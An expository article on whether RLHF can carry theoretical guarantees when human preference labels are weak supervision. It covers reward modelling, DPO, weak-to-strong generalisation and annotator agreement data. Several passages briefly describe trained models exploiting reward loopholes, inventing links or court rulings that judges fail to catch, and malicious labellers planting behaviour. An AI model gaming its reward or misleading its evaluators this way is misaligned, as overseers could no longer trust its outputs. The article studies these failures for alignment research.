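# Theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning from human feedback when the feedback is weak supervision

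## Background: preference training and weak supervision

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Human judges compare answers, a second model learns to predict the judges' choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

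RLHF depends on judges who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and that condition can fail. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human evaluator could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. A judge asked to compare two such programs would still pick one, and the model would be trained on that choice. Weak supervision is an older machine learning term for training on labels that are cheap, partial or wrong in places. A theoretical guarantee for RLHF in this setting would be a theorem of the form "if the labels and the models meet these conditions, the trained model will be at least this good". Whether such theorems exist, and how believable their conditions are, depends on the details of the training process.

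### Collecting comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a programmer to write a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number. For many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give household robots and self-driving cars as examples, and point out that even rules that look sensible often have loopholes, which the trained system then exploits. Human feedback replaces the written rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The main argument for using comparisons is that a good backflip is hard to define with a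 formula but easy to recognise.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. As a starting point for RLHF, they first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. A team of about 40 contractors then compared the model's own answers. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. A preference label records which of two responses a judge preferred.

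Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discuss a typical pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source, since officeholders change. The judge preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, not whether the judge knew the right name, looked it up, or simply liked the longer and more careful reply.

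### Fitting the reward model

The next step turns these choices into scores. It needs an assumption about how choices arise, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and a judge who sees two responses prefers the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

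The symbol $\succ$ means "the judge prefers", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the judge picks either response half the time. A gap of 1 in favour of the first response raises the chance that the judge picks it to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts who wins.

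The assumption is strong. It requires that all judges share one hidden reward and that a judge's chance of picking the worse response depends only on the gap in reward between the two responses, so judges almost never make mistakes when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues already rejected this last part in 2017, and modified the model to include a 10% chance that the human answered at random on any comparison, because people sometimes make mistakes on easy comparisons too.

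Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, fitting the rewards is a standard statistical exercise. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters, written $\phi$, to make the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

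as small as possible. Here $D$ is the set of preference labels, $y_w$ is the response the judge chose ("w" for winner), $y_l$ is the one the judge rejected, $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the labels. The expression inside the brackets is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the model scored the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, that pair adds about 0.13 to the average. If it scored the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the pair adds about 2.13. Minimising this loss is the same as finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely (statisticians call this maximum likelihood).

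The winner $y_w$ is whichever answer the judge picked, and nothing in the formula depends on whether that answer is true. If the judge in the South African example had picked "Jacob Zuma", the same training step would have raised that answer's score and lowered the correct answer's score.

The loss also leaves the absolute level of the reward undetermined, because it depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 100 points to every response to one prompt, for example, does not change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this choice does not affect the best policy in the last step of training, which is the same for any two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt.

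### Training the policy

In that last step, the language model serves as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing actions. Each action is a whole response, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels. The policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and training made higher-scoring responses more likely. The human judgments, right or wrong, affect the policy only through those scores.

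The aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses to prompts drawn from the training set. The second is a penalty, also averaged over prompts, for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the model produced by the imitation stage. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give.

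The penalty discourages the policy from producing responses that the reward model can't score reliably. The judges compared responses that came mostly from the reference model or something close to it, so the reward model was trained on few responses of other kinds, and its scores for those are guesses. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty, and add that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring responses.

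The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x, y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. So training starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, each half the time, and the reward model puts one of them 1 point ahead. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, which is exactly how often the Bradley–Terry judge would have picked it. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become about 22,000 to 1. A mild preference among the judges has become a near certainty in the policy, and it would have done so just as readily if the judges had been mildly mistaken.

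In practice $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses and is infeasible to compute, so developers approach the optimum step by step. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula above for the reward, which gives $r_\phi(x, y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when this expression is substituted into it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this result to train the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO is simpler to run, but it relies on the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so bad labels are as much a problem for it as for methods that train a reward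 model first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches preference data, a Bradley–Terry reward model and KL-penalised optimisation in that order, followed by DPO and its relatives.

### Weak supervision

In ordinary supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct label, the "ground truth". Such labels are expensive, so a branch of machine learning studies how to learn without them. In *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, Zhou sorts weak supervision into three types and illustrates them with image labelling.

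- **Incomplete** labels cover only some of the examples. Someone with 20,000 photos on a phone has named the people in 200 of them.
- **Inexact** labels are correct but too coarse. An album has the title "holiday with the dog", and nothing marks which photos the dog is in.
- **Inaccurate** labels are sometimes wrong. The person naming faces was tired and mixed up two cousins.

Zhou notes that the types often occur together. For example, a person who labels 200 photos may well get five of them wrong. Inexact labels are common in cancer diagnosis, according to the review *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis*. A pathologist marks a whole tissue slide as containing a tumour, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of the slide's many small patches contain it.

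Collecting more data, which helps almost everywhere else in machine learning, is not a reliable remedy under weak supervision. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* warns that additional weakly labelled data can make a model worse. A guarantee that assumes only a large number of labels is therefore of little use unless we also know what is wrong with them.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

This classical definition of weak supervision does not specify whether the source of the labels is more or less capable than the model that learns from them. For RLHF on very capable models, that difference in capability is the central issue. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to study it in a paper first released in December 2023. They could not experiment on models far beyond human ability, so they used a small language model in place of the human. The experiment has three parts.

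1. Train a small model on ground-truth labels for some task, then have it label a fresh set of examples. This small model is the *weak supervisor*, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a much larger pretrained model, the *strong student*, on those labels.
3. Train the same large model on ground-truth labels instead. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the teaching is good.

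The student might learn to reproduce its supervisor's labels, errors included, since it is trained to do exactly that. Burns and colleagues thought it could do better because a large pretrained model probably already represents much of what it needs for the task, so the labels need only identify the task. They called it *weak-to-strong generalisation* when the student outperforms the supervisor whose labels it learned from. This happened in most of their experiments, though the margin was much smaller on some tasks than on others.

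To measure how much better the student does, they defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of a test right, the student gets 61.5%, and the strong ceiling is 75%. The student has closed 1.5 of the 15 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 1.5/15, or 10%. A PGR of 100% would mean that the weak labels worked as well as true ones. A PGR of zero would mean that the student only matched its supervisor, and a negative PGR would mean that it did worse.

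A high PGR can go with a tiny improvement. If the ceiling were 62% instead of 75%, the same gain of 1.5 points would give a PGR of 75%. PGR is also an average over the test, so it does not show whether the remaining errors are scattered or concentrated on one kind of question. Computing it requires ground truth, which the experimenters have but nobody would have in the situation they are imitating.

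### Three questions

Weak supervision presupposes a correct label that the given label falls short of. Human feedback in RLHF fits this description naturally when a judge misses a bug in a program. It fits less clearly when two judges disagree about which of two poems is better, because there may be no correct label.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) ask whether preference training will remain effective when the supervision is unreliable. A theoretical guarantee would need a more precise definition of "effective". It could concern the reward model's accuracy on pairs like those the judges saw, or the quality of the final policy's responses, and proving the first does not by itself prove the second.

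The existing experiments only partly resemble preference training, which limits them as evidence about it. Burns and colleagues included reward modelling for ChatGPT among their tasks, alongside chess puzzles and standard language tests. But they measured how accurately the student predicted preferences and did not then train a policy against it. Their weak supervisor was also a small language model, whose mistakes may differ from a person's.

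## In what sense human preference labels are weak supervision

Preference datasets mix questions that have a correct answer, like the one about the million-line program, with questions that may have none, like the choice between two poems. A single comparison often involves both kinds.

### The label as the output of a channel

Weak supervision can be modeled as a channel, which in information theory takes in a message and outputs a copy that may contain errors. The input is the correct label $z^*$, and the output is the label $z$ that the judge gives, with $z = 1$ if the judge prefers the first response and $z = 2$ otherwise.

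Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe two versions of the process that produces $z$. In the usual one, a single human has a hidden reward function, and the label reflects that reward plus random noise. They think this is wrong in several respects and propose a fuller version, which for a comparison of two responses becomes

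$$z = f\big(v(x, y_1, y_2),\; j,\; c\big).$$

Here $j$ is one judge from a varied pool of people. The function $v$ gives what the judge sees, which may omit things that matter (the judge might see a program's text but not what happens when it runs). The context $c$ includes things like the instructions and how tired the judge is. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case that leaves out almost all of this, with $P(z = 1) = \sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$ for every judge in every context.

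The formula does not include the correct label $z^*$, and we could fully describe how judges produce labels without one. When we call the labels weak supervision, we add to that description $z^*$ and an error rate $P(z \neq z^*)$ that may depend on the prompt, the responses and the judge.

### Three things called noise

Suppose 100 judges each compare responses A and B once, and 60 choose A. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of A. The 60–40 split could have arisen in at least three ways.

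Suppose 60 of 100 judges choose response A over response B, which gives a fitted Bradley–Terry reward gap of 0.41. The judges may all want the same thing and A may be slightly better, so that each of them would choose A about 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry assumes this kind of randomness, and the fitted gap is then right. Alternatively, 60 judges may like short answers and always choose A, while 40 like thorough ones and always choose B. In that case nobody has made a mistake, but the gap doesn't describe any individual judge's preferences. Or A may contain a false statement that 60 of the judges failed to notice. Then B is the better response, but the fitted reward is higher for A.

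The 100 labels look the same in all three cases. Asking the same people again would expose the first case, because many of them would change their answers. It would not separate the other two, since someone who likes short answers and someone who missed an error would probably both repeat their choice. Telling those two apart requires checking the facts or asking the judges for their reasons. Often the data do not include a second label for the same comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

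Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 did (36%). One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which makes it hard to believe that a hidden preference produced those scores.

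These percentages are not error rates for preference labels, because they come from ratings rather than comparisons and software matched most of the pairs by similarity of meaning. Stronger evidence against treating the noise as harmless comes from PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the judges rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the high-inconsistency judges, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. Noise scattered evenly around a true value would not shift the average like this, although the result doesn't show which group was right.

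*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what Bradley–Terry training converges to when people disagree because they want different things. With unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, the trained model ranks responses by their Borda score, a measure from an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

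Suppose 60 people out of 100 rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Response A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C unanimously. If all pairs are equally common in the data, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the highest reward even though A would win a vote against either rival. B may well be the fairer compromise. Every label here accurately reports what somebody wanted, so there is no error rate to estimate, and collecting more labels only estimates the same compromise more precisely.

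### Whether a correct answer exists

Treating human feedback as weak supervision is easiest to justify where facts determine the correct judgment and people's judgments fall short of it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered with one click. People do worse when errors are harder to check. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looking for errors in a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical ones, even with no time limit.

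One argument against calling preference labels weak supervision is that people can differ on some questions without anyone being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on the view in some language research that annotators may disagree because of ambiguity, personal interpretation or differing values, and not necessarily because of measurement error. On this view, several responses may be acceptable, and pooling the labels into one reward hides all but one of them. Someone who prefers the sadder of two poems is not roughly estimating which poem is really better. The preference itself may be all there is to learn, in which case the label is not an imperfect substitute for a better one.

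This objection is right about some labels but not all, because even on a matter of taste, a label can be meant to match something other than the judge's own taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a judge might have. Under *extension*, judges stand in for the developers and try to choose as the developers would. Under *evidence*, they help the developers find out either a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they are a representative sample of the public with a right to decide.

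"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, describes its contractors in the first way and says the model was being aligned to the researchers' own preferences. A contractor's label was therefore a weak version of the label the researchers would have given, even on style. Authority is the only case in which the label doesn't approximate anything else. The table gives four of Coyne's examples, with the consequence for weak supervision in the last column.

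| Question | What settles it | Is a judge's label weak supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dosage correct? | The facts | Yes |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | The views of a community | Yes, but the target is a percentage, and one judge is one respondent in a poll |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly the developer's choice | Yes, if judges try to apply the developer's taste; no, if they apply their own |
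| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A decision by a representative public | No |

When labels on questions of taste extend the developers' taste, a guarantee can establish only that the developers will like the result. If the target is instead a community's view, a method that keeps only the majority's answer discards the split in opinion that it was supposed to estimate.

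Many comparisons also mix several rows of the table. In the example about the president of South Africa, the name was a matter of fact and the advice to check a recent source was a matter of style, but the judge gave one label for both. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments on separate qualities, so that one could at least tell which labels have a correct value.

### How often judges agree

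The most familiar agreement rates still come from the early RLHF papers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people picked the best of four responses, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries.

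Later projects mostly asked labellers to compare two responses, and agreement rates were roughly 72% to 77%, where guessing would give 50%. In the Reddit summarisation project, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. On the subset that the researchers had labelled most heavily, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021), labellers compared answers that a model had researched online. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not taken the screening test.

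Bai and colleagues found 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, which is an outlier. They had chosen workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement, and had let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so some of the disagreement may be about the meaning of those words.

Rates also depend heavily on the pair. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed about 80% of the time when a model's summary was up against a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same RLHF-trained model. More recent datasets show a similar spread:

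- *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, had students compare responses. They agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.
- *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four judgments per pair. Comparing each person with the others gave 67% agreement on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. All the judges had passed a test on pairs with obvious differences.
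- Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, gave 209 pairs to trained in-house experts and to members of the public, and allowed ties. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other saw none.
- *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 responses, with about five assessments each. Agreement between each person and the average of the others was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's model o3 reached 0.58 against the human average.

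In the result from Yan and colleagues, disagreement seems to come more from near-ties between responses than from opposed values, so the Bradley–Terry account of it is at least plausible for prompts on general knowledge, logic and mathematics.

It is much less plausible in mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses that four language models had written to invented mental-health prompts. After practising together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters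 or error. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

The 0.087 was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clear a response was about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews showed that the strict rater gave high marks only when a response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, not because of measurement error, and the interviews support that conclusion well on this factor.

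This figure does not translate directly into a rate of disagreement for RLHF. This form of the intraclass correlation counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but pairwise comparison removes such differences, because a judge who marks everything two points lower still puts any two responses in the same order. However, the strict psychiatrist saw almost every pair as a tie on boundaries, and pairwise comparison would not change that. If forced to choose, that psychiatrist would have to decide on some other ground, and the label would not record which.

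### Why agreement does not measure accuracy

If a question has a right answer and two judges each get it right with probability $p$, independently of each other, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 73% is therefore equally consistent with judges who are right 84% of the time and judges who are right 16% of the time, since swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged.

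Real judges aren't independent either. If both prefer the response with the dead links, they agree but are both wrong. Casper and colleagues note that annotators can make mistakes in the same direction, for example when instructions to choose text that meets certain constraints lead them to favour evasive answers.

Two results from the summarisation project are encouraging, but both use the researchers' opinions as the standard. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so part of the individual error averages out. When researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement with each other reached about 95%. One of them may have pointed out an error that the other had missed, or one may simply have given in.

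Agreement between labellers and researchers is even weaker evidence that the labels are correct when the labellers were selected for it, because they will tend to agree whether or not the researchers are right. Coyne reports that the InstructGPT team used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing contractors. A similar problem affects the evaluation of the trained model. Ziegler and colleagues call it perilous to evaluate a model with the same people who labelled its training data, because a good result shows only that training has matched their judgments, including any quirks that the model has learned to exploit.

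High agreement among judges is evidence that the labels are reliable when the judges are all trying to apply the same standard, whether factual accuracy or the developers' taste. But if a developer has recruited them to represent a divided public, near-unanimity would suggest that the sample is too narrow.

### Which feedback problems are label errors

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of human feedback into four groups: evaluators with the wrong goals, difficult oversight, data quality, and the limits of each feedback format. They treat the mismatch between one reward function and many people as a separate problem of the reward model. Only some of these problems are label errors, where $z \neq z^*$.

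Problems with human oversight make preference labels weak supervision. People make careless mistakes, judge without seeing everything relevant, face tasks beyond their ability, and are misled by confident-sounding responses. They may also overestimate what the model can do, which is the subject of *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). Another oversight problem is deliberate sabotage, where a malicious judge rewards bad behaviour to plant it in the model.

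Other problems would remain even if every label were correct. Unrepresentative judges can report their own preferences accurately, and the trained model will still suit the wrong people. If the training prompts differ from what users will ask, the labels will not cover some of those requests, however good the judges are. Comparisons also do not record how much better one response is than the other. Casper and colleagues give an example in which a judge always values option A at 1, but values option B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The judge prefers A in 60% of comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average by the judge's own scores.

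A label that rewards a bigoted answer is an error if the target is a fact or the developer's policy, but it may be accurate if the target is what a population believes.

The survey also classifies each problem as tractable or fundamental, where "fundamental" means that solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Carelessness and missing information count as tractable, while tasks too hard for humans to judge and responses that mislead them count as fundamental. These two fundamental problems cause label errors in the strict sense, and such errors are to be expected when the model has more knowledge than the judge.

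### When the description holds

Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions under which labels measure a preference: the judges understand the criterion in the same way, their views are stable, and the labelling task does not distort those views. Labels that meet these conditions can still be weak supervision, because a judge can have a stable preference for a false answer.

1. There is a target that does not depend on the labels. It can be a fact, the developers' judgment, or the share of a population that holds some view, but someone has to say which.
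2. The judges are all aiming at that target. If one of them takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may be entirely consistent, so repeating the questions won't reveal the problem.
3. Their choices carry information about the target. The three scores for "Hello" probably carried none.

Questions about dosages, arithmetic and working code meet the first condition, and clear instructions can do much to satisfy the second. A developer can test whether they meet the third by having someone establish the right answer for a sample of comparisons and counting how often, and on which kinds of question, the judges miss it. A comparison of two poems by judges who follow their own taste fails the first condition, so a theorem about recovering correct labels from weak ones does not apply to it, however well the judges agree.

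## What a guarantee would have to state

A theorem about RLHF on weak labels can be true without helping anyone train a model. For instance, its conditions may be impossible to check, or its guarantee may cover something other than the answers users get.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, come close to specifying what a developer would need to show. They outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for a model trained by debate. In debate, two models argue about a question and a judge, who may know much less than they do, decides who won. The safety case rests on four claims: training has reached the solution that the theory describes, the model at that solution makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, this share stays small once people are using the model, and the setting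 can tolerate that many mistakes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues think nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind. RLHF on weak labels needs more claims, because the judges' errors affect the policy through a reward model and because the student starts with knowledge of its own.

### 1. It names the target

A theorem can define the true reward as whatever generated the labels, rather than as a fact, the developers' judgment or a community's view, and then guarantee that the reward model converges to it. Suppose the judges like responses with web links but never click on them. The "true reward" then includes a bonus for links, whether or not they work. The theorem still holds, but a model trained on this reward learns to invent links.

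Buhl and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by excluding value judgments. Their model answers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, and they define honesty as giving correct answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats honesty and correctness as separate targets in its 2025 research agenda. Debate currently aims at correctness, but the institute would like a formal definition of honesty because honesty might be easier to guarantee. A model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief is honest but not correct, so a proof of one doesn't establish the other.

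### 2. Developers can check its assumptions about label error

Every theorem must assume something about label error, because a model trained on labels that are wrong often enough would learn the opposite of the target. One easy theorem is that if each judge picks the better response 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority verdict of enough judges is almost always right. But a developer cannot confirm the 80% without knowing which responses are better, and agreement among the judges does not show that.

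Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring the judges' accuracy on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and assuming that it carries over to other questions. They note that it may not carry over to questions nobody can verify, where a developer can only check that judgments look reasonable and show no known bias. It is also unknown how small the error has to be. They worry only about systematic error, because they expect random errors to cancel out during training. A guarantee therefore has to specify the kind of error as well as the amount.

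*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who checks a model's claims before accepting its answer. It states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. This makes the assumptions explicit, but anyone applying the guarantees still has to find bounds on both rates for their own application.

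Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that when a weaker model supplies the labels, there is often no random process to average over, because the same input gets the same wrong label every time. They instead make an assumption about how wrongly labelled examples relate to similar examples with correct labels, and they designed a test for it. They proved that a finite sample is enough to estimate whether the assumption holds, but that sample needs true labels. Checking every subset of examples exactly is also coNP-complete, and so impractical on large datasets, so they used a randomised shortcut. The test can show that the assumption is realistic on a benchmark, as they intended, but it can't certify a dataset whose true labels are unknown.

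A guarantee has to cover both errors in the labels and errors the reward model makes when it generalises from them, because even a known rate of label error does not determine how wrong the reward model is. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* separates these two kinds of error.

### 3. The student beats its supervisor and its pretrained self

A student's error rate is never more than its supervisor's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If the supervisor is wrong on 10% of examples and the student disagrees with it on 5%, the student is wrong on at most 15%. This bound holds for every student, but it is never lower than the supervisor's error rate, so it can't show that a student improves on its supervisor. Lang and colleagues found a similar problem in a published theorem. On a simple sentiment task, the theorem bounds the student's error on the labelled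 examples by $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate, which gives a bound of 36% when the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time.

A guarantee that the student beats its supervisor is not enough either, because the student may still do worse than the pretrained model did with good prompting. Suppose a well-prompted pretrained model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly. Training it on labels from a supervisor that is right 60% of the time produces a student that scores 70%, while training on true labels would have produced one that scores 90%. The student has closed a third of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so a theorem guaranteeing a positive PGR would hold, even though the developer would have gotten higher accuracy by prompting the model and skipping the training.

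*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) adopts two requirements for a non-trivial weak-to-strong result, which it credits to *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024). First, the student must converge to the target as the weak labels and the samples from the pretrained model grow in number. Second, the target must not be reachable from the weak labels alone or from the pretrained model alone.

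Requiring convergence rules out a student that outperforms its supervisor but keeps some of the supervisor's mistakes no matter how much data it gets. Somerstep and colleagues show that two common methods don't meet this requirement in their framework. The other requirement excludes two easy cases. In one, the weak labels are enough to reach the target because their errors average out, so pretraining isn't essential. In the other, the pretrained model is already good enough without the labels. A harder case might involve a pretrained model that is accurate about medicine but writes like an anonymous forum user, and a smaller model that writes like a careful doctor but gets the doses wrong. The student has to learn the smaller model's style without learning its dosing errors.

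Wu and Sahai instead require that, on a yes-or-no task, the student's error approach zero while the supervisor's approaches 50%, the rate of a coin flip. The student must also be able to reproduce every answer the supervisor gives, because a student that couldn't represent the supervisor's mistakes could avoid them much more easily. Two optional conditions compare weak supervision with the alternatives. The student should fail when trained only on as many true labels as the supervisor had, and a standard statistical method should fail to find the relevant structure in the unlabelled data.

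Conditions on what must fail without weak supervision help researchers tell whether a theorem is really about weak-to-strong generalisation. A pretrained model that already answered correctly would violate these conditions, and a developer would be happy to have it. Developers need a guarantee of convergence. They also need a guarantee that a student trained on the labels they actually have will be no worse than the model it started from, which convergence does not ensure.

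### 4. It holds on the responses that the policy produces

Suppose a theorem guarantees that a reward model is 99% accurate on new comparisons between the reference model's responses. The reference model invents a court ruling in one response out of 10,000, and the reward model scores that response 1 point above the others, which all score nearly the same. Comparisons that include it are so rare that they barely affect the accuracy. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of that response by about 22,000, so the policy gives the invented ruling roughly two-thirds of the time.

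The theorem still holds, because it concerns only the reference model's responses. A guarantee for the policy also needs an assumption about coverage, which is how well the labelled responses represent those the policy will produce.

### 5. It bounds regret

Accuracy gives every comparison the same weight. Imagine two reward models that each predict 90% of preferences correctly. One makes its mistakes on pairs of nearly equal answers, and the other makes them on pairs where one program deletes the user's files. A theorem that promised 90% accuracy would cover both, although the second could do far more damage. Regret measures that damage:

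$$\mathrm{Regret}(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi),$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the comparison class. The choice of class matters, since a low regret means little if every policy in the class is poor.

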